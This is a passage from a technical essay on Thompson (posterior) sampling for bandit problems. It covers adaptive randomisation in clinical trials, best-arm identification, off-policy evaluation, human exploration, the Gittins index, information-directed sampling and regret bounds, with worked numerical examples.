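Defenders reply that these results depend heavily on the rule and the setting. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, reproduced the 14% risk of a large imbalance in the wrong direction for posterior sampling, but found that independent fair coin tosses also produce such an imbalance about 7% of the time. When the success probability is above about 0.4 for the better treatment and 0.25 for the other, coin tosses are more likely to produce this imbalance than any adaptive rule they tested. The risk is therefore highest when the treatments differ least,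 which is also when a wrong assignment does the least harm.

The loss of power can also be small. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (Smith and Villar, 2018) reports a simulated 116-patient trial with normally distributed outcomes, in which a design based on Thompson sampling had 87% power and fixed randomisation had 90%, both with false-positive rates of about 5%. The Thompson sampling design gave 73% of patients the better treatment, compared with 50% under fixed randomisation.

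Robertson and colleagues recommend changing the analysis to account for time trends. A stratified analysis compares only patients treated in the same period. A re-randomisation test keeps the recorded outcomes fixed and reruns the allocation rule many times to see how often it produces a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the treatments are equivalent, the outcomes would have been the same under any allocation, so a trend does not invalidate the test. Both methods can reduce power, which may already be low in adaptive designs. Robertson and colleagues also cite work suggesting that only trends of more than 25% in the outcome probability cause serious problems, but the 0.20 drift in Thall and colleagues' simulation doubled the false-positive rate.

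In 2011, Korn and Freidlin concluded from simulations of Thall and Wathen's rule that adaptive randomisation offers trial participants little or no benefit. A reply written that year but published much later, *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), compares designs at the sample size each needs for 80% power. With success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.35, equal randomisation needed 219 patients and had 159 treatment failures on average, while Thall and Wathen's rule needed 218 and had 152. In two other settings, the rule needed two to five more patients than equal randomisation but had two or three fewer failures. An adaptive rule that targets a chosen ratio between the groups, instead of using the probability of being best, did slightly better.

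These gains are modest, and the reply used standard significance tests. Villar, who edited the reply for publication, warns in the same article that such tests can produce too many false positives under this kind of allocation.

Some trials use the approach, including I-SPY2, a long-running breast cancer trial that still adapts its randomisation to patients' responses (Norwood, Yau and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*). But Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) note in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* that adoption lags behind that of other adaptive designs.

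### Finding the best option

In best-arm identification, an experimenter cares only about finding the best option, not about the rewards earned along the way. Posterior sampling is poorly suited to this problem. Once an option has a 0.95 probability of being best, the agent tries another option only about once in 20 rounds, even though it already has a good estimate of the leader's reward and mostly needs more data on the runner-up.

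As a rough calculation, suppose the leader is well measured and the remaining doubt that it is best falls like e^(−rm), where m is the number of measurements of the runner-up and r is a constant. Posterior sampling measures the runner-up with a probability about equal to that doubt, so the wait for each new measurement of it is e^r times as long as the last. After n rounds, m has grown only like log n and the doubt has fallen only like 1/n. Measuring the runner-up so rarely keeps regret low, but the doubt would fall exponentially in n if the runner-up received a fixed share of the measurements.

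Russo's remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, adds a second draw. The agent first draws a model and notes the best option in it, I. It then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability β, usually set to 1/2. On heads, it measures I. On tails, it keeps drawing models until one has a different best option, J, and measures J. The probability of measuring option i is

α_i · [ β + (1 − β) · Σ_{j≠i} α_j / (1 − α_j) ].

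The first term covers heads, when i is the first option drawn. The sum covers tails, when another option j is drawn first and i replaces it with probability α_i/(1 − α_j). If β = 1/2 and three options have probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 of being best, the agent measures them with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, which raises the runner-up's share from 4% to 40%.

This method still doesn't require the agent to know the probabilities, but it needs more redraws as confidence grows. If the leader's probability is 0.999, finding a model with a different winner takes about 1,000 draws on average. Computing the probabilities may then take less computation. Another of Russo's rules, top-two probability sampling, computes them and then measures, with probability β, the option most likely to be best, and otherwise the second most likely.

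Russo tested the rules on five options with success probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5, starting from uniform priors. Ordinary posterior sampling needed over 60% more measurements than top-two Thompson sampling to reach 95% confidence that one option was best, and over 250% more to reach 99%. The top-two rules needed fewer than half as many measurements as equal allocation. Russo proves that with β = 1/2, doubt about which option is best shrinks exponentially, at no less than half the best possible rate. The proof assumes a prior on a bounded set of parameters, and reaching the best rate exactly requires tuning β to the problem.

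### Evaluating a different rule from logged data

Companies often want to estimate how a new recommendation rule would have performed using only an old rule's records. Suppose half of a website's visitors are sports fans, and a posterior-sampling agent shows a sports article to fans with probability 0.8 and to other visitors with probability 0.2. When shown the article, fans click on it 10% of the time and others 2%. The click rate among visitors who saw the article is 8.4%, but showing it to everyone would give 6%.

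Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that the visitor had of seeing the article. A fan's click counts as 1.25 clicks and another visitor's as 5. Per 1,000 visitors, the 40 clicks from fans and 2 from others then add up to 60, which is the right answer. More generally, if the old rule took action a with probability α(a|x) for a visitor with features x, and the new rule would take it with probability π(a|x), the estimated average reward of the new rule is the average of

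reward · π(a|x) / α(a|x)

over all recorded decisions. The old rule must have had some chance of taking every action the new rule might take.

A system that runs posterior sampling by drawing models doesn't record α(a|x). Its owner has to compute the probability at the time of each choice or store enough of the posterior to reconstruct it later. Jeunen thinks Monte Carlo estimates for every decision take too much computation for most applications. Errors in the estimates are also a problem because an action's weight is 1 divided by its probability. An action with probability 0.05 should have a weight of 20, but if 100 draws give an estimate of 0.03, the weight becomes 33. If they give 0.07, it becomes 14, and if they give zero, the weight is undefined.

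Correlations matter here too. For a linear model with shared weights, Jeunen puts each action's mean and variance into the formula for independent Gaussian arms. That formula is correct only if the agent draws each action's reward separately. In the commuter example with a correlation of 0.9, it gives a probability of 0.64 for the route that looks better, whereas the probability under joint draws is 0.87. Rewards on that route would then receive about 1.4 times their proper weight, and rewards on the other route would receive little more than a third of theirs.

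This kind of evaluation depends on how likely the agent was to take the action, so α(a|x) should be computed from the distribution the agent actually sampled from, even if that distribution is not the correct posterior.

### Do people choose this way?

Psychologists also need the probability of each recorded choice, so that they can measure how well a model predicts what people do. *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem* (Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis, 2015) compares several models of how people chose repeatedly between options whose average rewards changed over time. It reports evidence that a substantial number of participants considered the probability that an option offered the highest reward. Changing rewards make this a useful test because uncertainty about an option grows while a person ignores it, so an option that looked bad some time ago becomes more likely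 to be the best one.

The rival models are easier to tell apart when there are only two options. For Gaussian beliefs, the two-arm formula in the previous section shows that the choice probability under posterior sampling depends on the difference in estimated rewards divided by the combined uncertainty. A basic softmax rule uses only the difference, while an upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus for uncertainty about each option.

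Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, tested these differences in two experiments. One paired a random option with one whose reward was fixed, and the other used two random options. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, which reanalyses choices by 44 of the participants, gives Gershman's combined model as

P(left) = Φ( β · (Q_L − Q_R) / √(σ_L² + σ_R²) + γ · (σ_L − σ_R) ).

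Q is the estimated reward of an option and σ is the uncertainty about it. β is a fitted slope, unrelated to the β of Russo's coin. Posterior sampling is the case β = 1 and γ = 0. A positive γ adds a preference for the more uncertain option.

In that model, each option starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 100, and individual rewards have a noise variance of 10. Suppose a person has tried the left option once and estimates its reward at 5, but has not tried the right one. Posterior sampling chooses left with probability 0.68. If the person then tries the right option and its estimate stays at 0, the probability rises to 0.88, because the right option's reward is less uncertain. Under softmax, the probability would not change, because the estimates still differ by 5. If the left option's estimate had been 0 after one try, with the right option still untried, posterior sampling would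 choose each option half the time, while an upper confidence bound rule would favour the untried one.

Gershman found evidence that people chose more consistently when their combined uncertainty about the two options was low, as posterior sampling predicts, but that they also had a separate preference for the more uncertain option. A model with both effects fitted the choices best. In these two-option tasks, choice frequencies therefore partly follow the probability of being best but do not match it.

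When there are three or more options, posterior sampling can favour an uncertain one without an added bonus for uncertainty. Suppose three options have the same estimated reward, but one is far more uncertain than the others. Its probability of being best is close to 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of about 1/4, so posterior sampling chooses the uncertain option more often.

Later work also supports mixtures of exploration strategies. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) found that 985 people combined uncertainty bonuses, randomness that depended on uncertainty, and randomness that did not. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports that, in a task with three options, Thompson sampling with occasional random choices and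 a bonus for new options predicted held-out choices better than an upper confidence bound model or a hybrid of the two.

All these models assume that people compare the options each time they choose. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* challenges this assumption with models from the study of animal behaviour, in which an agent decides whether to stay with its current option or leave.

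## Why randomise if some deterministic rule is always at least as good?

An agent with a fixed prior and unlimited computing power never needs to randomise. Suppose it faces a single choice between two treatments, one with an expected success rate of 2/3 and the other with 1/2. Any random choice between them has an expected rate between the two, so the agent does at least as well by choosing the better one for certain. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) gives the general Bayesian argument. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so no mixture of actions is better than the best action in it.

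The argument extends to a whole sequence of choices. Suppose a posterior-sampling agent writes down a long list u of random numbers before the first round and works through it, instead of generating the numbers as it goes. Its behaviour has the same distribution as before. But once the list exists, every history leads to one definite action, so the agent is following a deterministic policy π_u. The Bayesian regret (BR) of posterior sampling is therefore an average over deterministic policies:

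BR(posterior sampling) = E_u[ BR(π_u) ].

The Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is an average over deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies has regret no higher than the average. This argument assumes that the world does not react to how the agent chooses. It doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the player's strategy in advance, where randomising helps.

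Outcome matching is an example of randomising that only does harm. If it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who predicts rain on a random 60% of days is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, while one who predicts rain every day is right 60% of the time. Both see the same weather afterwards, so the forecaster who matches outcomes is less accurate and learns nothing extra.

Posterior sampling also takes actions that look worse, but the agent can learn from them. When it can't, posterior sampling is as wasteful as outcome matching. Min, Moallemi and Russo (2020) point out in *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* that the greedy choice is optimal in the last round, when the agent can no longer use what it learns. Russo and colleagues give the example of choosing a portfolio of public securities. An investor can test a strategy on past returns without buying anything,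 so there is no reason to experiment with real money.

### When a try is worth its cost

Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm 2 gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent can find out which by trying arm 2 once.

A greedy agent takes arm 1 forever because 0.6 is higher than arm 2's average of 0.5. If arm 2's reward is 1, the agent loses 0.4 per round, so its average loss is 0.2 in every round.

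Posterior sampling picks each arm with probability 1/2 until it first tries arm 2. If arm 2's reward is 1, the agent spends an average of one round on arm 1 before finding out, and so loses 0.4 on average. If arm 2's reward is 0, the agent loses 0.6 on its only try. The total loss averages 0.5, however many rounds follow.

An agent that always tries arm 2 first loses nothing if that arm pays 1 and loses 0.6 if it pays 0, so its average loss is 0.3. This deterministic rule beats posterior sampling, which is consistent with the general argument that some deterministic rule must do at least as well.

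Dynamic programming finds such rules by working backwards from the last round. With one round left, the agent should take arm 1. With n rounds left, trying arm 2 gives an average of 0.5 now and 0.8 in each later round, because the agent then knows which arm is better. This totals 0.5 + 0.8(n − 1), compared with 0.6n for staying with arm 1, so trying arm 2 is better whenever at least two rounds remain.

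This example is easy because one try resolves all the uncertainty. In general, the calculation must cover every posterior the agent might reach. With up to 100 results, two Bernoulli arms give about 4.6 million possible combinations of success and failure counts, and ten arms give about 3 × 10²². Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, note that even storing the optimal policy is generally infeasible.

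### The Gittins index

The calculation splits into a separate problem for each arm when the arms are independent and future rewards are discounted, so that a reward t rounds away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1. The solution is the Gittins index, which *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains as a comparison of each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

To find an arm's index, imagine that the only alternative is a sure payment of λ per round. The agent may try the arm and switch to the sure payment whenever it likes. The index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between trying the arm and taking the sure payment at once. For the all-or-nothing arm, this means

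λ/(1 − γ) = ½ · 1/(1 − γ) + ½ · γλ/(1 − γ), so λ = 1/(2 − γ).

The left side is the value of taking λ for ever. The right side is the value of trying the arm, which either pays 1 for ever or pays 0 once, after which the agent switches to λ. If γ = 0.9, the index is 0.91. The arm's average reward is 0.5, but the agent should try it before any known arm that pays less than 0.91.

An arm with a constant reward of 0.6 has an index of 0.6, so the agent should try the all-or-nothing arm first if γ is above 1/3. Scully and Terenin prove that always taking the arm with the highest index is optimal. Their theorem requires each arm's posterior to stay the same while the agent takes other arms, so it fails for correlated arms. The index can also be hard to compute. Even a Bernoulli arm with a beta prior has infinitely many possible posteriors, so in practice people use approximations or bounds.

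Discounting also changes what counts as a good rule. With γ = 0.3, the all-or-nothing arm has an index of 0.588, so the index rule always takes the 0.6 arm and its undiscounted regret grows by 0.2 per round. That is the right choice for someone who cares so little about the future, but not for someone who wants low regret over many rounds. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, make this objection to judging posterior sampling against the Gittins index.

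A version of the index for a known, finite number of rounds avoids the problem. In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) proves near-optimal regret guarantees for it when rewards and priors are Gaussian. In the paper's experiments, one version appears to improve on posterior sampling.

### Rules that depend only on the posterior

The deterministic rules above require the number of remaining rounds or the discount rate. Posterior sampling requires neither, since its choice probabilities depend only on the posterior. Among rules with this property, randomising can make a large difference.

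Russo and Van Roy show this with two actions. Action 1 is known to succeed half the time. Action 2 succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent assigns probability p to 3/4. Suppose a deterministic rule chooses action 1 at some value of p. The result gives no information about action 2, so p stays the same and the rule chooses action 1 in every later round. If action 2 is better, the agent loses 1/4 per round. A deterministic rule can avoid this only by always choosing action 2, which loses 1/4 per round if action 2 is worse. Either way, average regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

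A deterministic agent can limit the damage if it knows the number of rounds T. Let p start at 1/2, and suppose the agent gives up on action 2 once its failures exceed its successes by k. If action 2 is better, the chance of giving up on it wrongly is (1/3)^k. If it is worse, the agent needs an average of 2k tries to give up, at a cost of 1/4 each. The average loss is therefore roughly

T/(8 · 3^k) + k/4.

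For 1,000 rounds, the best k is 6, with a loss of about 1.7. For a million rounds, the best k is 12, with a loss of about 3.2. An agent that used k = 6 for a million rounds would lose about 173.

Posterior sampling has no cut-off to set. When failures exceed successes by six, it still takes action 2 about once in 730 rounds, which gives it a chance to discover a mistake. Upper confidence bound methods can avoid getting stuck without randomising, but they do so by tracking the round number.

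Icard argues that randomising can strictly benefit an agent with limited memory, even if it is otherwise ideally rational. An agent that keeps only its posterior has a mild form of this limitation. It does not record how many rounds it has spent on action 1, so it cannot decide to try action 2 again after a certain number of those rounds.

Looking one step ahead does not avoid this trap either. The knowledge-gradient rule values an observation by the expected improvement in the next greedy choice. If p = 0.2, one success raises action 2's expected success rate to only 0.46, still below 0.5, so no single observation can change the choice. The rule therefore assigns no value to trying action 2 and never tries it, even though several successes in a row would change the choice.

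If the number of rounds is known, one can also adjust posterior sampling itself. Min and colleagues shrink or shift the distribution the agent draws from. For example, they reduce its variance as the last round approaches, so that the agent becomes greedy at the end. They tune these adjustments by simulating many bandit problems and using a gradient method to increase the average reward.

That method requires a formula for the probability of each choice, which is usually easier to find for the drawn parameter than for the action. Min and colleagues therefore treat the drawn parameter as the agent's choice, which they can do because the two descriptions are equivalent. The tuned rules did better than ordinary posterior sampling in short problems, and also in a long problem of the kind that suits posterior sampling well.

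### Actions that are never the best

Posterior sampling takes an action only if the action might be optimal. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world and three actions:

| Action | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

C has by far the highest average reward, but it is not optimal in either state. Its probability of being optimal is zero, and it is not the greedy choice under any model the agent could draw. Posterior sampling therefore picks A or B at random and learns the state from the result. It picks the wrong one half the time, so it loses an average of 0.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

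Always playing C loses 0.1 per round, so it is better than posterior sampling for fewer than five rounds, equal at five and worse after that. A website that sees each visitor three times, and has to learn each visitor's taste from scratch, would lose 0.3 per visitor by always playing C and 0.5 by posterior sampling.

C is attractive because it is safe, but other actions that are never optimal can be worth taking for the information they provide. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. An extra action, action 0, gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good action. This reward is never above 1/2, but it identifies the good action immediately. Posterior sampling never takes action 0 and tries the others one by one. With K = 100, it makes an average of 49.5 wrong tries and loses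 1 on each. An agent that starts with action 0 and then takes the good action loses about 0.97 in total on average.

Sometimes the agent can get the extra information without giving up any expected reward. Suppose one of 1,024 items is valuable, and in each round the agent spreads one unit of investment evenly over any set of items, earning the share it put on the valuable one. Spreading the unit over half of the remaining candidates has the same expected reward as putting it all on one of them, and it rules out half of the candidates. An agent that keeps halving finds the item in ten rounds and loses about 9 units of reward in total. Only investments in a single item can be optimal, so posterior sampling checks items one at a time and loses about 512. Upper confidence bound methods have the same weakness, because they also choose only actions that could still be optimal.

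### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling to deal with these cases. For each action, the agent calculates the expected regret of taking it now and the expected information gain about which action is optimal. It then chooses the distribution π over actions that minimises

(expected regret under π)² / (expected information gain under π).

This is the information ratio, which also appears in the analysis of ordinary posterior sampling. An action that cannot be optimal can still have a low ratio if it reveals enough. The gain counts only information about the optimal action, so the agent does not accept regret to learn facts that would not affect its choice.

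The argument against randomising does not rule it out here, because the ratio is not linear in the action probabilities, so a mixture can have a lower ratio than any single action. Russo and Van Roy prove that some mixture of at most two actions always minimises the ratio.

Suppose one action gives no information and has expected regret r, while the other reveals the optimal action and has a larger expected regret s. The solution is to take the revealing action with probability r/(s − r), or with certainty if this ratio is 1 or more. For the 0.6 arm and the all-or-nothing arm, r = 0.2 and s = 0.3, so the agent tries the all-or-nothing arm at once, which is the best rule for two or more rounds. For A, B and C, r = 0.1 and s = 0.5, so the agent tries A or B with probability 1/4 and otherwise plays C. It takes four rounds on average to learn the state, with an expected regret of 0.2 in each.

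The long-run average losses in the three examples are:

| Example | Greedy rule | Posterior sampling | Information-directed sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 arm and all-or-nothing arm | 0.2 per round | 0.5 in total | 0.3 in total |
| A, B and C | 0.1 per round | 0.5 in total | 0.8 in total |
| Revealing action, K = 100 | 0.97 in total | 49.5 in total | 0.97 in total |

Information-directed sampling does better than posterior sampling on A, B and C for up to three rounds but worse from the fourth. It minimises a ratio for the current round, which is an imperfect substitute for planning over all rounds. The greedy rule succeeds in the last example only because the revealing action happens to have the highest average reward.

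In simulations by Russo and Van Roy, information-directed sampling also outperformed posterior sampling on ordinary Bernoulli, Gaussian and linear bandits. But it requires more computation because the agent has to estimate an information gain for every action.

### Settling for a good enough action

When there are more actions than rounds, finding the best one may not be worth the effort. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider a very large number of actions, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Trying an action once reveals its reward exactly. With infinitely many actions, some untried action is always better than everything tried so far, so posterior sampling never repeats an action. Its average reward stays at 1/2 even though rewards close to 1 are available. With a discount factor of γ, its total loss is 1/(2(1 − γ)).

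A simple alternative is to stop at the first action that pays at least 1 − ε. The search takes about 1/ε tries, each losing about 1/2, and the agent then loses an average of ε/2 per round. The discounted loss is at most about

1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − γ)).

The best choice is ε = √(1 − γ), which gives a loss of about 1/√(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99, the agent accepts any action with a reward of at least 0.9 and loses about 10, compared with 50 for posterior sampling. If γ = 0.9999, the losses are about 100 and 5,000.

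Russo and Van Roy generalise this idea as satisficing Thompson sampling. The designer picks a target action that is easier to identify than the optimal one, such as the lowest-numbered action within ε of the best. The agent then draws a model and takes that model's target action instead of its optimal one. It therefore chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is the target, so the two descriptions are still equivalent.

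The target should need little information to identify. Identifying the best of a million equally promising actions takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first with a reward of at least 0.9 takes about 4.7 bits, however many actions there are. In the example with A, B and C, a tolerance of 0.1 allows C as the target in both states, so the agent has nothing to learn. C is the right target for fewer than five rounds but the wrong one for more, so the designer still has to decide how much future rewards matter.

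### Posterior sampling as an optimisation rule

None of these alternatives explains what posterior sampling itself optimises, if anything. Qu and colleagues offer an answer for two arms. They replace total regret with S, the sum over all future rounds of each round's squared expected regret. Under mild conditions on the rewards, posterior sampling keeps S finite. The ordinary Bayesian regret over T rounds is at most √(ST), so making S smaller also lowers this bound.

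Let m be the posterior average of the better arm's mean reward, and let x be the expected reward of the agent's next choice, which depends on the probability it gives each arm. Qu and colleagues show that the rule with the smallest S chooses x to minimise

(m − x)² + ν · x.

The first term favours the arm with the higher average. When ν is positive, the second term favours the arm with the lower average. The right ν depends on how much each arm would reduce future squared regret. Posterior sampling minimises the same expression but sets ν to the covariance between θ₁ − θ₂ and its sign (+1 if arm 1 is better, −1 if arm 2 is). This covariance is large when the agent is unsure which arm is better and the difference between them could be large.

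For the two treatments with posteriors Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,1), m is 3/4 and the covariance is 5/18. The minimum is at x = 3/4 − 5/36 = 11/18, which is the expected success rate when the agent gives the first treatment with probability 2/3.

This expression has its minimum at x = m − ν/2, so any rule for two arms with different averages fits it if we set ν to twice that rule's expected regret in the round. Fitting this form therefore doesn't distinguish posterior sampling from other such rules. The more informative result is that, for posterior sampling, ν is a natural measure of uncertainty.

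Qu and colleagues also prove that multiplying this covariance by any constant other than 1 makes the agent stop learning too early under some priors. In the example with the 0.6 arm, halving the covariance moves the minimum to x = 0.675. The agent cannot expect more than 0.6, so it gets as close as it can by always taking the known arm. Doubling the covariance fails if the known arm pays 0.4 instead. The minimum is then at x = 0.2, and the agent again gets closest by always taking the known arm, even though the other arm has the higher average.

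Posterior sampling is still not the best rule by this standard. In a simulation with two Bernoulli arms and uniform priors, an approximation to the optimal rule had over 30% less ordinary regret than posterior sampling after 20 rounds. When one arm is known and the other has a Gaussian posterior, the optimal rule always takes the uncertain arm unless its posterior mean is more than 0.276 standard deviations below the known reward. At that threshold, posterior sampling takes the uncertain arm only 39% of the time.

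Posterior sampling also keeps taking an arm that is worse on average even when there is almost nothing left to learn about it. With posteriors of Beta(5,4) and Beta(500,500), it takes the second arm in about 36% of rounds. Qu and colleagues propose setting ν to zero whenever the arm with the higher average also provides more information, so that the agent always takes that arm. In their simulation from these starting beliefs, the change reduced regret significantly.

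## How does the equivalence turn confidence bounds into regret bounds?

Posterior sampling is rarely the best rule, but its regret can still be low. Russo and Van Roy proved this for a wide range of problems in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, using an argument from upper confidence bound algorithms. Although those algorithms never randomise, the argument carries over because, given the history, the action that posterior sampling takes has the same distribution as the optimal action.

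### Choosing by upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound algorithm takes the action with the highest U_t(a), a bound that the action's mean reward is unlikely to exceed given the history. A common choice for U_t(a) is the action's average reward so far plus √(log t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries and another has averaged 0.5 over four. Their bounds are about 0.82 and 1.58, so the algorithm takes the second. If that action still averages 0.5 after 50 tries, its bound will have fallen to about 0.82, and the algorithm will start taking the first action again. The log t term slowly raises the bound of any action the agent neglects, so the agent eventually tries it again.

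To bound the regret in round t, add and subtract U_t(A_t):

f_θ(A*) − f_θ(A_t) = [f_θ(A*) − U_t(A_t)] + [U_t(A_t) − f_θ(A_t)]
≤ [f_θ(A*) − U_t(A*)] + [U_t(A_t) − f_θ(A_t)].

Only the inequality step depends on how the algorithm chooses its action. A_t maximises U_t, so U_t(A_t) is at least U_t(A*), and replacing the subtracted U_t(A_t) with U_t(A*) cannot make the right side smaller.

The term f_θ(A*) − U_t(A*) is positive only if the bound fails at the optimal action, which is unlikely. The term U_t(A_t) − f_θ(A_t) is the width of the bound at the chosen action, or how far the bound lies above that action's true mean. Regret compares the agent with an optimal action it may never have tried, but the width depends only on the action it has just taken. If the width is large, the agent has little data on that action, and the new observation will help to narrow the bound.

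### The same split for posterior sampling

Posterior sampling does not maximise U_t, so it needs a different step. Let U_t be any function that the history determines. Given H_t, its values are fixed numbers, and A_t and A* have the same distribution, so

E[U_t(A_t) | H_t] = Σ_a α_t(a) · U_t(a) = E[U_t(A*) | H_t].

Now add and subtract U_t(A*) in the expected regret, then use this equality to replace one of the two terms:

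E[f_θ(A*) − f_θ(A_t) | H_t]
= E[f_θ(A*) − U_t(A*) | H_t] + E[U_t(A*) − f_θ(A_t) | H_t]
= E[f_θ(A*) − U_t(A*) | H_t] + E[U_t(A_t) − f_θ(A_t) | H_t].

Averaging over histories and summing over rounds gives the 2014 decomposition:

Bayesian regret = E Σ_t [U_t(A_t) − f_θ(A_t)] + E Σ_t [f_θ(A*) − U_t(A*)].

The terms are still the confidence width at the chosen action and the failure of the bound at the optimal one, but the inequality is now an equality.

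Russo and colleagues stress that the history must determine U_t. The true mean reward f_θ does not qualify, because it depends on θ. Using f_θ as U_t would wrongly imply that posterior sampling has zero regret. For the two treatments with posteriors Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,1), the expected value of f_θ(A*) is 3/4, while that of f_θ(A_t) is only 11/18.

The earlier example with the 0.6 arm and the all-or-nothing arm shows what each rule does with the same bounds. Natural bounds are 0.6 for the first arm and 1 for the second, and they never fail. For any rule, the expected regret in a round is the width plus the failure plus the expected difference U_t(A*) − U_t(A_t). In the first round these are:

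| Rule | Width | Failure | Expected difference in bounds | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference in bounds is never positive for an upper confidence bound algorithm and averages zero for posterior sampling. A greedy agent has neither guarantee. Here the confidence width at its chosen arm is zero, so it keeps incurring regret without learning anything.

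### Any sequence of bounds will do

The decomposition holds for every sequence of functions U_t, including useless ones. For the two treatments, the expected regret in the next round is 5/36, or 0.139. If U_t is the 95th percentile of each treatment's posterior, the width term is 0.355 and the failure term is −0.216. If U_t is zero for both treatments, the width term is −0.611 and the failure term is 0.75. The terms add up to 0.139 in both cases, but only the percentiles are useful in a proof, because bounds like these rarely fail, and they narrow as data accumulate.

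Posterior sampling never computes any of these functions, so someone proving a regret bound can choose U_t afterwards, and a better choice gives a better guarantee for the same algorithm. An upper confidence bound algorithm uses its U_t to act, so improving the bounds means changing the algorithm.

Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with simulations of a linear model with ten unknown weights and 100 actions. Over 1,000 rounds, two published confidence-bound algorithms had average regrets of 339.7 and 198.7, compared with 97.5 for posterior sampling. They had chosen favourable values for the two algorithms' free parameters, and they attribute the gap to overly loose confidence bounds. However, a confidence-bound algorithm whose width they tuned by trial and error for those 1,000 rounds had an average regret of 68.9. The decomposition gives posterior sampling the best available guarantee, but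 it doesn't show that posterior sampling outperforms every algorithm that uses confidence bounds.

### A guarantee for finitely many actions

Suppose there are K actions and every reward lies between 0 and 1. For an action that the agent has tried n times, take the interval

average reward ± √((2 + 6 log T)/n),

cut off at 0 and 1. Let U_t be its upper end. An untried action gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

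Confidence interval failures add at most K, the number of actions, to the expected regret. The probability that a given action's interval ever excludes the action's true mean during the T rounds is at most 1/T. A failure adds at most 1 to the regret per round, or T over all rounds, so each action contributes at most 1 to the expected regret.

The widths cost more. An action's first try contributes at most 1. After n tries, its interval has a width of at most 2√((2 + 6 log T)/n). Since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, an action that the agent takes N times contributes at most

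1 + 4√(2 + 6 log T) · √N.

The sum of √N over the actions is largest when the agent divides its T rounds equally between them, which makes it √(KT). Adding everything up, and noting that regret cannot exceed T when there are fewer rounds than actions, gives

Bayesian regret ≤ 2 min(K, T) + 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)).

This holds for any prior, including one that links the actions. Posterior sampling can use those links even though the intervals in the proof ignore them.

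The bound guarantees that the average regret per round goes to zero, but it is very loose for realistic numbers of rounds. With ten actions, it gives no information below about 9,100 rounds, because it exceeds T, the largest possible regret. It is about 9,590 at 10,000 rounds and about 116,600 at a million, or 0.12 per round.

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the logarithm from the regret bound without changing the algorithm. They used the same decomposition with a smaller bonus, √(log(T/(Kn))/n), which drops to zero once the agent has tried an action T/K times. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, an action tried 100 times gets a bonus of 0.15, compared with 0.76 in the proof above. Bounds this tight fail more often, but they show that the expected shortfall is at most 6√(K/T) per round. Over all T rounds, the failures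 add at most 6√(KT) to the regret and the widths add at most 7.6√(KT), so the Bayesian regret is at most 14√(KT) for any prior.

No algorithm can do better than this by more than a constant factor, since under some priors every algorithm has a regret of at least √(KT)/20. The constants are far apart, however, as the figures for ten actions show:

| Rounds | Russo and Van Roy's bound | Bubeck and Liu's bound | Unavoidable regret under the hardest priors |
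| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9,590 | 4,430 | at least 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 116,600 | 44,300 | at least 158 |

A bound that holds for every prior can't show how much a good prior helps. Bubeck and Liu also study a two-armed problem in which the agent knows the two mean rewards but not which arm has which. They show that if the means differ by Δ, a rule based on posterior sampling has regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ, however many rounds there are.

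The √T in the regret bound comes from adding up confidence widths that shrink like 1/√n. In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) study an agent whose goal is to choose actions at random with a preference for high rewards, instead of always taking the best one. Their version of posterior sampling draws a model and then samples an action from the distribution that would be right if that model were true. Regret then depends on the squared widths, which shrink like 1/n and add up to only about log T if the strength of the preference stays fixed.

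### A guarantee on average

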